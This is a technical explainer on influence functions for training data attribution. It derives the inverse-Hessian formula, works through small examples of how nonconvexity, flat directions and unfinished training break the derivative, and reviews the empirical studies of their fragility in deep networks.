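# Why influence functions are unstable in deep neural networks, and how finite differences are used to estimate them

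## Influence functions and the derivative they rest on

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. The idea comes from statistics, and machine learning researchers use it for training data attribution, the search for the training examples behind a given behaviour of a model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several uses of attribution, including detecting test material that has leaked into the training data and diagnosing a model's failures without retraining it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence estimates for language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

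Influence function estimates can be badly wrong for deep neural networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often erroneous for deeper ones. Later researchers have disputed how to interpret that result. Part of the problem is that an influence function is a derivative, and its derivation relies on assumptions about the training loss that are usually false for deep networks. One alternative is to change an example's weight by a finite amount, retrain the model, and divide the change in the model by the change in weight.

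### From removing an example to changing its weight

Suppose a model has learned from n training examples, z₁ to zₙ. Its parameters θ are the adjustable numbers inside it. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z, and training looks for the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

J(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures how a model would differ if example z had been missing, by training again without z and comparing the results. Each example needs its own training run, and because training is random, the runs must be repeated with different seeds. In *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, testing 50 removals on GPT2-small, a small language model, took 2,550 runs, because each of 50 random seeds required one run with all the data and 50 with an example missing.

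An influence function avoids the retraining by treating removal as a change of weight. Add a term ε L(z, θ) to the objective, so that z carries the weight 1/n + ε instead of 1/n. At ε = 0 nothing has changed. At ε = −1/n the example's weight is zero and it has dropped out. (The remaining sum still carries the factor 1/n rather than 1/(n−1), but a constant factor does not move the minimum.) The response function is the map from ε to the parameters that training then reaches:

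θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

So θ(0) is the trained model and θ(−1/n) is the model trained without z.

In this report, a positive ε means more weight, and removal is ε = −1/n. Koh and Liang (2017) use the same convention in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the paper that brought the method to neural networks. Some other papers use different sign conventions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) count a reduction in weight as positive in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, so removal is +1/n. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report the effect of removal itself in *Under the Influence*, which flips the sign of the final formula.

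### The derivation

At a minimum the gradient, the list of slopes in every parameter, is zero. For the reweighted objective this means

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The equation holds for every ε near zero, so its left side stays constant as ε varies and its derivative in ε must also be zero. The parameters move with ε, which brings in the chain rule:

[∇²J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

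Now set ε = 0. The second term in the bracket vanishes, and what remains there is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, evaluated at θ(0). Write g for the example's own gradient, ∇L(z, θ(0)). Then

H dθ/dε + g = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g

This is the influence function of z on the parameters. The vector −g points in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on z, and the inverse Hessian rescales it. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the training loss in different directions. The formula divides the gradient's component in each of these directions by the curvature, so a curvature of 2 halves the component and a curvature of 0.01 multiplies it by 100. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples, because the parameters move furthest in directions that raise the loss on those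 examples only a little.

A shift in thousands of parameters is hard to interpret, so researchers usually ask about the loss on a test example, one the model did not train on. Let T(ε) be that loss at the parameters θ(ε), and let q be its gradient at θ(0). By the chain rule, again at ε = 0,

dT/dε = qᵀ dθ/dε = −qᵀ H⁻¹ g

Multiplying by the weight change −1/n gives the estimated effect of removal:

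T(−1/n) − T(0) ≈ (1/n) qᵀ H⁻¹ g

If the right-hand side is positive, removing z raises the test loss, so z was helping. Grosse and colleagues point out that the last step also works for other measurable quantities, such as the score a model gives to a particular output. For each test example, one computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product H⁻¹q once, and each training example then requires only its gradient and a dot product. That product takes a lot of computation for a large network, so practical methods approximate H⁻¹q.

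### What each assumption does

The derivation needs a twice-differentiable loss because it differentiates the zero-gradient equation, which already contains first derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a loss without this property using a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose "hinge" loss has a sharp corner. When they set the derivatives at the corner to zero, the formula considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they used a slightly smoothed version of the loss in the formula, with the same trained weights, the predictions were close to the actual changes.

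Training must also have reached a minimum, so that ∇J(θ(0)) is zero. If training stopped early, the gradient is not zero, and further training would move the parameters even with every weight unchanged.

The third requirement is that the Hessian H be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. H then has an inverse, so H dθ/dε = −g has exactly one solution. Positive definiteness also guarantees that the derivative dθ/dε exists. The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which an equation defines one quantity as a smooth function of another, and here it implies that a differentiable branch of minima θ(ε) passes through θ(0).

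That guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of θ(0). Strict convexity of the whole loss extends it, because a strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, so where training starts makes no difference to where it ends. Koh and Liang assume both strict convexity and a positive-definite Hessian. The first doesn't imply the second. For example, θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its curvature at the minimum is zero. Bae and colleagues assume strong convexity, which keeps every curvature above a fixed positive bound. They add that if each example's loss is strongly convex, the reweighted objective is guaranteed to be strongly convex only up to the point where the example is removed, because beyond that point the example has negative weight. As Sindlinger and colleagues note, neural networks usually violate these conditions, because their losses are not convex and they are rarely trained to convergence.

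### A worked example: the mean of five numbers

For example, a model with a single parameter θ can be fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimizing the average loss, where the loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². The minimum is at the mean, θ(0) = 4. There, the gradient for z is 4 − z and the Hessian is 1, so the influence of z on θ is z − 4, which is 6 for the number 10. Removing 10 changes its weight by −1/5, so the predicted change in θ is −1.2 and the predicted new mean is 2.8. The actual mean of the other four numbers is 2.5.

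| Number removed | Influence on θ | Predicted change in θ | Exact change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +0.60 | +0.75 |
| 2 | −2 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +6 | −1.20 | −1.50 |

Every assumption holds here, but the nonzero predictions are still a fifth too small because the response function is nonlinear. For the number 10 it is θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), so the exact change is 6ε/(1 + ε), while the derivative alone gives 6ε. The same nonlinearity makes the prediction too large when a second 10 is added. The mean rises by 1.0, and the derivative predicts 1.2. The error from removing a number shrinks in larger datasets because removal is a smaller step in ε. With n numbers, the exact change is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, a difference of about 0.1% when n is 1,000.

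Estimating the change in test loss adds a second straight-line approximation, whose accuracy depends on the test example. If we remove the 10 again, the formula predicts that the loss for a test value of 0 falls by 4.8, and it actually falls by 4.875. For a test value of 3, the formula predicts a fall of 1.2, but the loss falls by only 0.375. That loss started at 0.5, so the prediction implies a negative squared error, which is impossible.

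In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error in a more realistic convex model, a regularised logistic regression (a linear classifier) trained on pictures of clothing. They raised the weights of training examples by finite amounts, solved for the new optimum, and ranked the examples by their effect. The ranking from the inverse-Hessian formula agreed less with this true ranking as the weight change grew.

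### Checking an estimate by retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is too slow for routine attribution, but it is the usual way to check influence estimates. The experimenter picks some training examples, retrains the model without each one in turn, and compares the measured changes in test loss with the predicted changes.

Retraining can start from the parameters already trained on the full data (a warm start) or from a fresh random initialisation (a cold start). Bae and colleagues explain that both reach the same minimum when the loss is strongly convex, so the choice then affects only the running time. In a neural network, the two starts can lead to different parameters. A warm start is the more natural comparison for a derivative, which describes small movements around the trained model. A cold start is closer to the original question of what the model would have been without the example.

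Researchers usually summarise the comparison as a correlation between predicted and measured changes. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs lie along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of values, so it measures only how well the predicted order of the examples matches the measured order. Basu and colleagues think Spearman is often the better choice, because users of these methods mostly want the influential examples ranked correctly.

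An error of scale changes neither correlation. In the table above, both equal 1 even though the predictions are too small. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) describes two small networks that both had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 in absolute value. The estimates followed the true changes in loss in one network but were far from them in the other.

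### The first test on a neural network

Statisticians developed influence diagnostics in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly on linear models and small datasets. Koh and Liang cite a 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg with 24 data points and ten parameters. Their first check, in 2017, used a far larger but still convex problem, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They chose a test digit that the model misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

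Koh and Liang then tried a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition. To make repeated retraining practical, they used only 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST training set. This network violated the assumptions. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps (another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12), and the Hessian was not positive definite. They therefore added 0.01 to each of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is called damping. They removed the 100 most influential training images one at a time, each time retraining from a warm start for 30,000 steps, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes.

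That number was encouraging for a formula used outside its assumptions, and it helped make influence functions popular in deep learning. But it came from a very small network and from the examples with the largest predicted effects, where a real signal is most likely to stand out from the noise of retraining. The warm start also made agreement more likely by keeping the search near the original parameters.

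### From a derivative to a finite difference

Retraining without an example and differentiating at ε = 0 both describe the same curve, the response function. Leave-one-out retraining takes a finite step along it, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) observes for single examples and groups alike, and the influence function replaces that step with a straight-line estimate. One can also work in the other direction and estimate the slope from a step. A finite difference is the change in a quantity between two settings divided by the distance between them. For the test loss T and a weight change h, called the step size, it is

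[T(h) − T(0)] / h

The step h may be positive or negative. If T has a derivative at zero, the quotient approaches that derivative as h approaches zero. The same quotient can be used for the parameters. In the five-number example, the derivative is 6. Removing the 10 is a step of h = −1/5 and gives (2.5 − 4)/(−0.2) = 7.5, while a step of h = 0.01 gives about 5.94.

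## How a non-convex loss breaks the derivative at zero

The influence formula does not require the loss to be strictly convex. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call it a misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses. The implicit function theorem only requires θ(0) to be a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, even if the loss is non-convex elsewhere. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, proved a version that only requires the Hessian to be invertible.

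Deep networks can violate even these weaker conditions, and then the derivative may not exist. Where it does exist, it can still predict the effect of removing an example badly, because removal changes the example's weight by 1/n rather than by an infinitesimal amount, and because retraining may end in a different minimum. Both problems occur in losses with one or two parameters, which can be checked by hand. In the one-parameter examples below, the training example z has the loss L = θ, so its gradient g is 1 everywhere and changing its weight changes the slope of the training loss by the same amount at every θ.

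### Nearly flat directions

Take a training loss with two parameters, θ₁²/2 + 0.001 θ₂²/2, so that the curvatures are 1 and 0.001. Suppose the example's gradient is (1, 1). The inverse Hessian divides each component by its curvature:

H⁻¹g = (1/1, 1/0.001) = (1, 1000)

The predicted effect of removing one example out of 1,000 is to change the two parameters by (0.001, 1). Nearly all of the estimated change is in the second parameter, even though both matter equally to the example's loss.

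A large response can be correct. This training loss is exactly quadratic, and if the example's loss is linear, the minimum does move that far, because the curvature along θ₂ is so small. But small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. If a researcher estimates the small curvature from a sample of the data, an estimate that is 0.0005 too high turns the 1000 into 667, and one that is 0.0005 too low turns it into 2000. The same error in the larger curvature changes the result by 0.05%. An error of 0.01 in the second component of the gradient shifts the response by 10.

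The prediction for a test loss also depends on the test gradient q. When q = (1, 0), the flat direction contributes nothing and qᵀH⁻¹g is 1. Changing q to (1, 0.01) raises qᵀH⁻¹g to 11.

Schioppa and colleagues cite measurements in which most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian cluster near zero, and they describe inverting such a Hessian as a considerable source of error. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues, 2023) adds that flat directions can spread the estimated change into parameters that have little to do with the example.

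If a curvature is exactly zero, H has no inverse. If the example's gradient has a component of 1 in that direction, the equation H dθ/dε = −g becomes 0 · x = −1 there, which has no solution. When the training loss is flat along the whole direction, the reweighted objective also has no minimum, because the parameter can keep moving downhill forever. But if the example's gradient has no component in that direction, the equation becomes 0 · x = 0, and every x solves it.

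*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls classical influence functions ill-defined for networks with non-invertible Hessians. This is correct for the parameters, but the influence on a prediction can still be well-defined. Suppose a model outputs the product of two weights, a and b, and has training loss (ab − 1)²/2. Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. At a = b = 1, the curvature is 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). An example with loss (ab − 3)²/2 has gradient (−2, −2) there. This gradient has no component along the flat direction, because moving that way leaves the output unchanged to first order. Negating the gradient and dividing by the curvature of 2, while ignoring the flat direction, gives a parameter response of (1, 1). The output ab therefore changes at a rate of 2, which is correct.

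The pseudoinverse skips the flat directions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it to extend the formula to minima of this kind, and point out that symmetries shared by the training loss and the example's loss meet the condition automatically. The position along a flat direction then depends on the history of training, which the formula leaves out. In a small network trained on concrete-strength data, they found that the gradient of the measured output had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the omission hardly mattered. Their theorem assumes that the nonzero curvatures stay above a fixed positive bound, so it covers exactly flat directions better than the nearly flat ones that produce the factor of 1000.

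### A derivative valid only for tiny steps

The curvature at a minimum describes the loss only nearby, and a valley with a nearly flat floor may have steep walls. A simple case is the training loss μθ²/2 + θ⁴/4, where μ is a small positive number. Adding εθ and setting the slope to zero gives the equation for the response:

μθ + θ³ + ε = 0

At ε = 0, the solution is θ = 0 and its derivative is dθ/dε = −1/μ, which equals −100 for μ = 0.01. The table compares the straight-line prediction with the exact solution.

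| ε | Predicted θ (−100ε) | Exact θ(ε) | Quotient θ(ε)/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.01 | −0.0099 | −99 |
| 0.001 | −0.1 | −0.068 | −68 |
| 0.01 | −1 | −0.2 | −20 |
| 0.1 | −10 | −0.457 | −4.6 |

The formula omits the θ³ term. At θ = −0.01 that term is only 1% as large as μθ, but at θ = −0.2 it is four times as large. The loss therefore rises so steeply that the parameter stops well short of the predicted point.

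A change of scale shows where the derivative stops working. Write θ = √μ · u. The equation becomes

u + u³ = −ε/μ^(3/2)

so everything depends on the ratio of ε to μ^(3/2). When ε is far below μ^(3/2), u is small, the cubic term is negligible, and θ is close to −ε/μ, as the derivative predicts. When ε is far above μ^(3/2), the cubic term takes over and θ is close to −∛ε. For μ = 0.01 the crossover is at ε = 0.001, where the prediction is already almost half as large again as the true change.

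Removing one of n examples is a step of size 1/n, so the estimate is reliable only if n is well above 1/μ^(3/2), which is 1,000 for μ = 0.01 and 1,000,000 for μ = 0.0001. With μ = 0.0001 and 100,000 examples, the formula predicts that removal moves θ by 0.1, but the true change is 0.02.

H and g give no indication of this. If the quartic term is κθ⁴/4 instead of θ⁴/4, the crossover moves to μ^(3/2)/√κ, but the Hessian and the gradient at the minimum stay the same. Basu and colleagues call the difference between the predicted change and the actual change after retraining the "Taylor's gap". They found a large gap in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

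At μ = 0 the response is θ(ε) = −∛ε. It is continuous and has one value for every ε, but the quotient θ(ε)/ε is −100 at ε = 0.001 and −10,000 at ε = 0.000001. Its magnitude keeps growing as ε shrinks, so the derivative at zero does not exist. Flat directions alone can cause this, since the loss θ⁴/4 is strictly convex.

### Jumps between minima

If μ is negative, the same loss has a hump in the middle and a minimum on each side. With μ = −1 and a constant added, the loss is (θ² − 1)²/4, which is zero at θ = −1 and θ = 1. The curvature, 3θ² − 1, is 2 at both minima, so the formula gives a derivative of −1/2 at each.

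Suppose the trained model is at θ = 1. Adding εθ with a positive ε raises the objective at the right-hand minimum by about ε and lowers it at the left-hand one by about ε. At ε = 0.001, the right-hand minimum has moved to 0.9995, as the derivative predicts, but the global minimum is now at −1.0005. If θ(ε) means the global minimiser, it has jumped by about −2, and the difference quotient is about −2,000. Halving ε roughly doubles the quotient, so it has no finite limit as ε approaches zero.

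In the derivation in their appendix, Koh and Liang assume that the reweighted minimiser approaches the original one as ε goes to zero, and then expand the gradient around the original. The assumption fails for this loss because the global minimiser approaches −1 as ε goes to zero from above, while the trained model is at 1.

Two minima of exactly equal depth would be a coincidence, but a near tie causes almost the same problem. Suppose the left-hand minimum is higher by 0.001. The global minimiser then has a derivative of about −1/2 at zero, and the formula is accurate until ε reaches about 0.0005, where the tilt cancels the difference in depth and the minimiser jumps by −2. In a dataset of 1,000, adding a second copy of the example raises ε to 0.001, which is past the jump, so the derivative at zero misses nearly all of the change.

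Training, however, uses gradient descent, which moves the parameters downhill in small steps and may end at a different minimum from the global one, depending on where it starts. With ε = 0.001, a run from θ = 1 ends at 0.9995, as the formula predicts. A run from θ = −0.5 ends near −1. It would also end there if the example's weight were unchanged, so the difference of −2 between the two models comes from the starting point, not the example.

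The local theorem describes a nearby minimum, but Schioppa and colleagues stress that retraining isn't guaranteed to reach it. In non-convex models, initialisation affects the result of retraining more than the data do, according to *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which cites Bae and colleagues for this point.

Starting from the trained parameters does not always help, because a local minimum can disappear. As ε grows, the right-hand minimum moves left and flattens, and its curvature reaches zero at θ = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, when ε = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385. At ε = 0.38, the minimum is at 0.63, while the formula gives 0.81. At ε = 0.39, the right-hand minimum no longer exists, so gradient descent from θ = 1 ends at −1.156, while the formula gives 0.805.

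A weight change of 0.385 is very large for one example in a large dataset, but shallow minima vanish at much smaller changes. The loss −mθ²/2 + θ⁴/4, with m positive, has minima at ±√m, and the weight change needed to remove one of them is 0.385 m^(3/2). For m = 0.01 that is 0.000385, which is less than the change of 0.001 from removing one example of 1,000. If the trained model is at −0.1, removal destroys that minimum and the parameter moves by 0.23 to the other side, whereas the formula predicts a move of 0.05.

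### Saddle points and unfinished training

The loss (θ² − 1)²/4 has a local maximum at θ = 0, between its two minima, where the gradient is zero and the curvature is −1. In a model with many parameters, a point with zero gradient that curves up in some directions and down in others is a saddle point. The formula still gives −1/(−1) = +1 at θ = 0. The maximum moves at that rate, reaching about 0.01 when ε = 0.01, in line with the theorem of Schioppa and colleagues, which applies to any stationary point with an invertible Hessian. But gradient descent from θ = 0 moves left, down the tilt, and stops at about −1.005, so the predicted change of +0.01 has the wrong sign and is about a hundred times too small.

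Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that if training converges to a saddle point, the derivative of the final parameters diverges, because any small change in the loss pushes the parameters away from it. On this hump, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies a small displacement by 1.1, so 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000.

Negative curvature is common in practice. Schioppa and colleagues found a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, but their regularisation strength was only about 0.0001. Lyu and colleagues examined the 500 eigenvalues with the largest absolute values in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Their results suggest that strong enough regularisation removes the negative ones when the network is trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. With squared error, the strength required may be too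 high to use.

Such eigenvalues can also mean that training stopped before it reached a minimum. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), early stopping and non-convex objectives often leave the Hessian singular or with negative eigenvalues. Unfinished training causes errors even when all the curvatures are positive. For example, if the loss is θ²/2 and training stops at θ = 0.1, the slope there is still 0.1. Suppose the formula predicts that removing one of 1,000 examples moves θ by +0.001. If retraining then runs to the minimum, θ goes from 0.1 to 0.001, a change of −0.099. This change combines −0.1 from the leftover training with +0.001 from removing the example.

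Schioppa and colleagues show that, away from a stationary point, the formula gives the nearby point where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the starting point. Here, the +0.001 moves θ from 0.1 to 0.101, where the slope of θ²/2 − 0.001θ is again 0.1. Nothing in a real training run would make it stop at that point.

Unfinished training also matters more in flat directions, where the parameters respond slowly to a change in an example's weight. Suppose two runs of gradient descent on a quadratic loss have the same start and the same steps of 0.1 times the gradient, but the example's weight is slightly different in one of them. In a direction with curvature 1, the difference between the runs reaches 99% of its final value within 44 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.001, it reaches only about 10% after 1,000 steps and 63% after 10,000. The response of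 1000 in the first example would be about 95 after 1,000 steps. The inverse Hessian gives the response after unlimited training, and few networks train long enough to get close to it in the flattest directions.

### A missing derivative or an inaccurate one

The next table shows the effect of removing one example out of 1,000 (ε = −0.001) for each of the one-parameter losses above and for the flat direction of the first example. The third column gives the derivative of the minimiser tracked in the last column.

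| Training loss and starting point | Formula's prediction | Derivative at ε = 0 | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001θ²/2, at 0 | +1 | −1000 | +1 |
| 0.01θ²/2 + θ⁴/4, at 0 | +0.1 | −100 | +0.068 |
| θ⁴/4, at 0 | none | none | +0.1 |
| (θ² − 1)²/4, at −1, nearest minimum | +0.0005 | −1/2 | +0.0005 |
| (θ² − 1)²/4, at −1, global minimum | +0.0005 | none | +2.0005 |
| (θ² − 1)²/4, at 0, by gradient descent | −0.001 | none | +1.0005 |
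| θ²/2, stopped at 0.1, trained to the minimum | +0.001 | −1 | −0.099 |

The formula can return a finite number even when the derivative it is supposed to equal does not exist, as happens for the global minimum and the hump. A larger dataset does not help in these cases, because however small 1/n becomes, the global minimiser still jumps by 2 and the parameter still moves off the hump to one side.

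In the second row, the derivative exists but the step is too large for it to give an accurate estimate, and a larger dataset does help. If the curvature stays at 0.01, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 cuts the error from nearly half of the true change to about 0.01% of it. In the last row, the derivative of the minimiser is correct, but the comparison starts from a point that is not the minimum.

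### A bound on the error

Lyu and colleagues prove a bound for the case in which the derivative exists and the step is finite. Write H₋ for the Hessian of the training loss without example z, taken at the original parameters, and estimate the change in the parameters on removal as

Δ = (1/n) H₋⁻¹ g

For a quantity f that depends on the parameters, such as a test loss, the error is then limited by

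|f(θ(−1/n)) − f(θ(0) + Δ)| ≤ (C_f / σ) · (C_H / 2) · ‖Δ‖²

Here σ is the smallest curvature of the loss without z, C_H bounds how fast the Hessian of that loss changes with the parameters, and C_f bounds how fast f changes.

The proof first bounds the gradient at the estimated parameters, which would be zero if the curvature were constant. Since the Hessian can change by at most C_H per unit of distance, the size of this gradient is at most (C_H/2)‖Δ‖². The proof then bounds the distance to the true minimum. Because the curvature is at least σ everywhere nearby, a gradient of size r means the minimum is at most r/σ away. Multiplying this distance bound by C_f bounds the error in f.

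A small σ does damage twice, because it also makes Δ longer. Since ‖Δ‖ is at most ‖g‖/(nσ), the bound is at most

C_f C_H ‖g‖² / (2 σ³ n²)

Halving the smallest curvature makes this bound eight times larger, and doubling the dataset makes it four times smaller. The bound also grows when examples have large gradients or the loss's curvature changes quickly. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) proved an earlier bound of this kind in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. It shows that the estimate is accurate when regularisation is strong or the third derivative of the loss is small.

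The largest curvature does not appear in this bound, which implies that a large curvature makes the estimate worse only if the Hessian also changes quickly. Basu and colleagues, by contrast, partly attribute bad estimates in deep networks to large curvatures.

For the loss μθ²/2 + θ⁴/4 with f(θ) = θ, the bound is 3|ε|³/μ⁴. Dividing it by the predicted change, |ε|/μ, gives 3(ε/μ^(3/2))², which contains the same threshold as before, μ^(3/2). With μ = 0.01 and a step of ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0003 and the true error is about 0.0001. At ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.3, three times the predicted change, and the true error is 0.032.

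The estimate in the bound uses the Hessian without z, while the ordinary influence function uses the Hessian with z. In the five-number example, removing the 10 lowers the Hessian from 1 to 0.8, so Δ is −1.2/0.8 = −1.5, which is exact. For one example in a large dataset, the two Hessians are usually close, but not in flat directions. If the total curvature in a direction is 0.001 and z, one of 1,000 examples, has a curvature of 0.5, then z contributes 0.0005, so removing it halves the total and doubles the response. Koh, Ang and colleagues found that the estimate with the updated Hessian had a very small error in most of their settings, even where the ordinary influence estimate was far off. Updating the Hessian requires a new inversion for every removal.

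The bound also assumes that the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and that the curvature stays above σ throughout a region containing the original, estimated and retrained parameters. These assumptions rule out most of the failures above, including a jump to another minimum, a saddle point and an unfinished run.

Even where the conditions hold, the bound is too loose to serve as an error bar for a network. Lyu and colleagues measured its terms on a handwritten-digit network from which they wanted to remove a whole class. The term (C_H/2)‖Δ‖² was about 1.09 before being multiplied by C_f/σ. If the smallest curvature σ were 0.001, the bound would allow an error of more than 1,000 in the parameters.

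Lyu and colleagues instead use the bound to compare ways of restricting the update to a tenth of the parameters. This restriction adds a term to the bound for the part of the gradient that the update cannot match. When they chose parameters with large gradients and enough curvature, the bound fell slightly, and accuracy on the remaining digits was 94.95%, compared with 93.38% for the full update and 98.09% for retraining. Choosing a tenth at random raised the bound and gave 87.85% accuracy. Choosing a tenth with low activity on the removed class gave a lower bound than the random choice, but accuracy fell to 57.18%. The bound separated the good choices from the bad ones but ranked the bad ones incorrectly. Lyu and colleagues note that they did not verify the bound's assumptions on this network.

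## What Basu, Pope and Feizi measured

One-parameter losses can show how an influence estimate fails, but not how often estimates fail that way in real networks. Basu and colleagues studied this by experiment and presented the results at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in May 2021. One of the few successes of influence estimates in deep learning at the time was on Koh and Liang's network, which had about 2,600 parameters. Basu and colleagues tested networks of up to 25.5 million parameters to find out for which others the estimates match retraining.

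Their argument is empirical. In each experiment they estimated the effect of removing training examples on a test loss, retrained the network without each example, and correlated the two sets of numbers. They did not prove a theorem about instability or propose another way to estimate influence. They suggested four possible causes of failure:

- Because the loss is non-convex, retraining from different starting points can lead to different parameters with about the same loss.
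- The curvature at the trained parameters may be very large in very deep networks, which would widen the "Taylor's gap" between predicted and actual changes.
- Large networks need an approximate inverse-Hessian-vector product, and the approximation may be poor.
- Architectures differ in the shape of the loss around the trained parameters.

The paper's formulas contain a sign error. They give the effect of removing a training point as its influence divided by n, but under the paper's own definition the factor should be −1/n, as in Koh and Liang. The error is probably only in the text, since using the wrong sign throughout would have made good estimates correlate negatively with the retraining results.

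### Iris: a network with an exact Hessian

The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements each. A network for this task can be so small that a computer can invert its Hessian exactly, which removes one source of error. Basu and colleagues trained each network on the full training set for 60,000 steps of gradient descent. For the test flower with the highest loss, they then compared the influence estimates for the most influential sixth of the training flowers with the results of 7,500 steps of warm-start retraining.

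Weight decay made the largest difference. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Taylor's gap was also larger without weight decay, including in networks with a smooth activation function.

However, this comparison changes both weight decay and damping. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001. In an exactly flat direction, the formula then multiplies the gradient by 1,000, a factor set by the damping constant, not the data.

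The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network width rose from 8 to 50 units, and it was considerably lower in eight-layer networks than in shallow ones. To see whether the error of the Taylor approximation grew with depth, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared the sizes of the predicted and actual parameter changes. These agreed less in deeper networks, especially beyond five layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose steadily with depth, and they partly attribute the poor estimates to this increase.

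The third proposed cause explains little here. When Basu, Pope and Feizi replaced the exact inverse Hessian with the stochastic approximation that large networks need, the correlation fell only marginally, although it fell more in deeper networks.

These correlations are imprecise because a sixth of the dataset is at most 25 flowers. If the flowers were a random sample, the usual 95% intervals would be roughly 0.63 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.82 and 0.21 to 0.78 for one of 0.56. These intervals overlap, so the drop as width increased could be partly chance, although the correlation fell consistently across the widths tested. The intervals for 0.97 and 0.508 are about 0.93 to 0.99 and 0.14 to 0.75. They do not overlap, so the difference between the networks with and without weight decay is much harder to explain by chance.

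### Repeating the Iris experiments

Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiments 50 times, varying the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with five units per layer. Using analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance, they found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the disagreement to a difference in statistical rigour, because the original study reported no significance tests. Networks with weight decay still did better than those without it.

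Unlike the original study, the replication by Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer and computed influence from that layer's gradients alone. Training a top layer on frozen lower layers amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, as Koh and Liang note about a similar set-up. That problem is convex no matter how many frozen layers are underneath, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of depth when every layer is trained. Epifano and colleagues also removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss instead of the most influential ones.

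They did find poor estimates in larger networks. They tested a small fully connected network and two convolutional networks, LeNet and the deeper VGG13, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the estimates became much worse as the number of parameters rose. They describe this as consistent with the original study. The two groups disagree about small networks and the cause of failure, but both found low correlations in large networks.

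Epifano and colleagues suspect the validation procedure is at fault. One of their objections is that Spearman correlation can be high even when the estimates are far off. This is a fair reason to doubt high correlations, but it cannot explain why others are low.

Their objection to warm-start retraining is more relevant to the low scores. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the network left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had compared warm starts with retraining from scratch and found small parameter differences and similar correlations. But Bae and colleagues point out that such analyses use strong regularisation or train to convergence, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of retraining but isn't typical of how people train neural networks.

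Bae and colleagues also varied the size of a fully connected network trained on a tenth of MNIST. They split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts and found that none was strongly related to depth. The part due to the linear approximation shrank as the network became wider, which is hard to reconcile with a Taylor's gap that grows with width. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Bae and colleagues measured distances between network outputs instead of correlations, but both groups found that weight decay helps.

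### Can a large top eigenvalue be the cause?

The inverse Hessian divides by the curvature, so directions with large eigenvalues contribute less to the estimate. Errors in small eigenvalues therefore affect the estimate far more than errors in large ones, as in the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.001.

Small eigenvalues also amplify noise. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) calculates that the variance of the estimate along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/curvature². The variance is therefore 100 million times as large in a direction with curvature 0.01 as in one with curvature 100.

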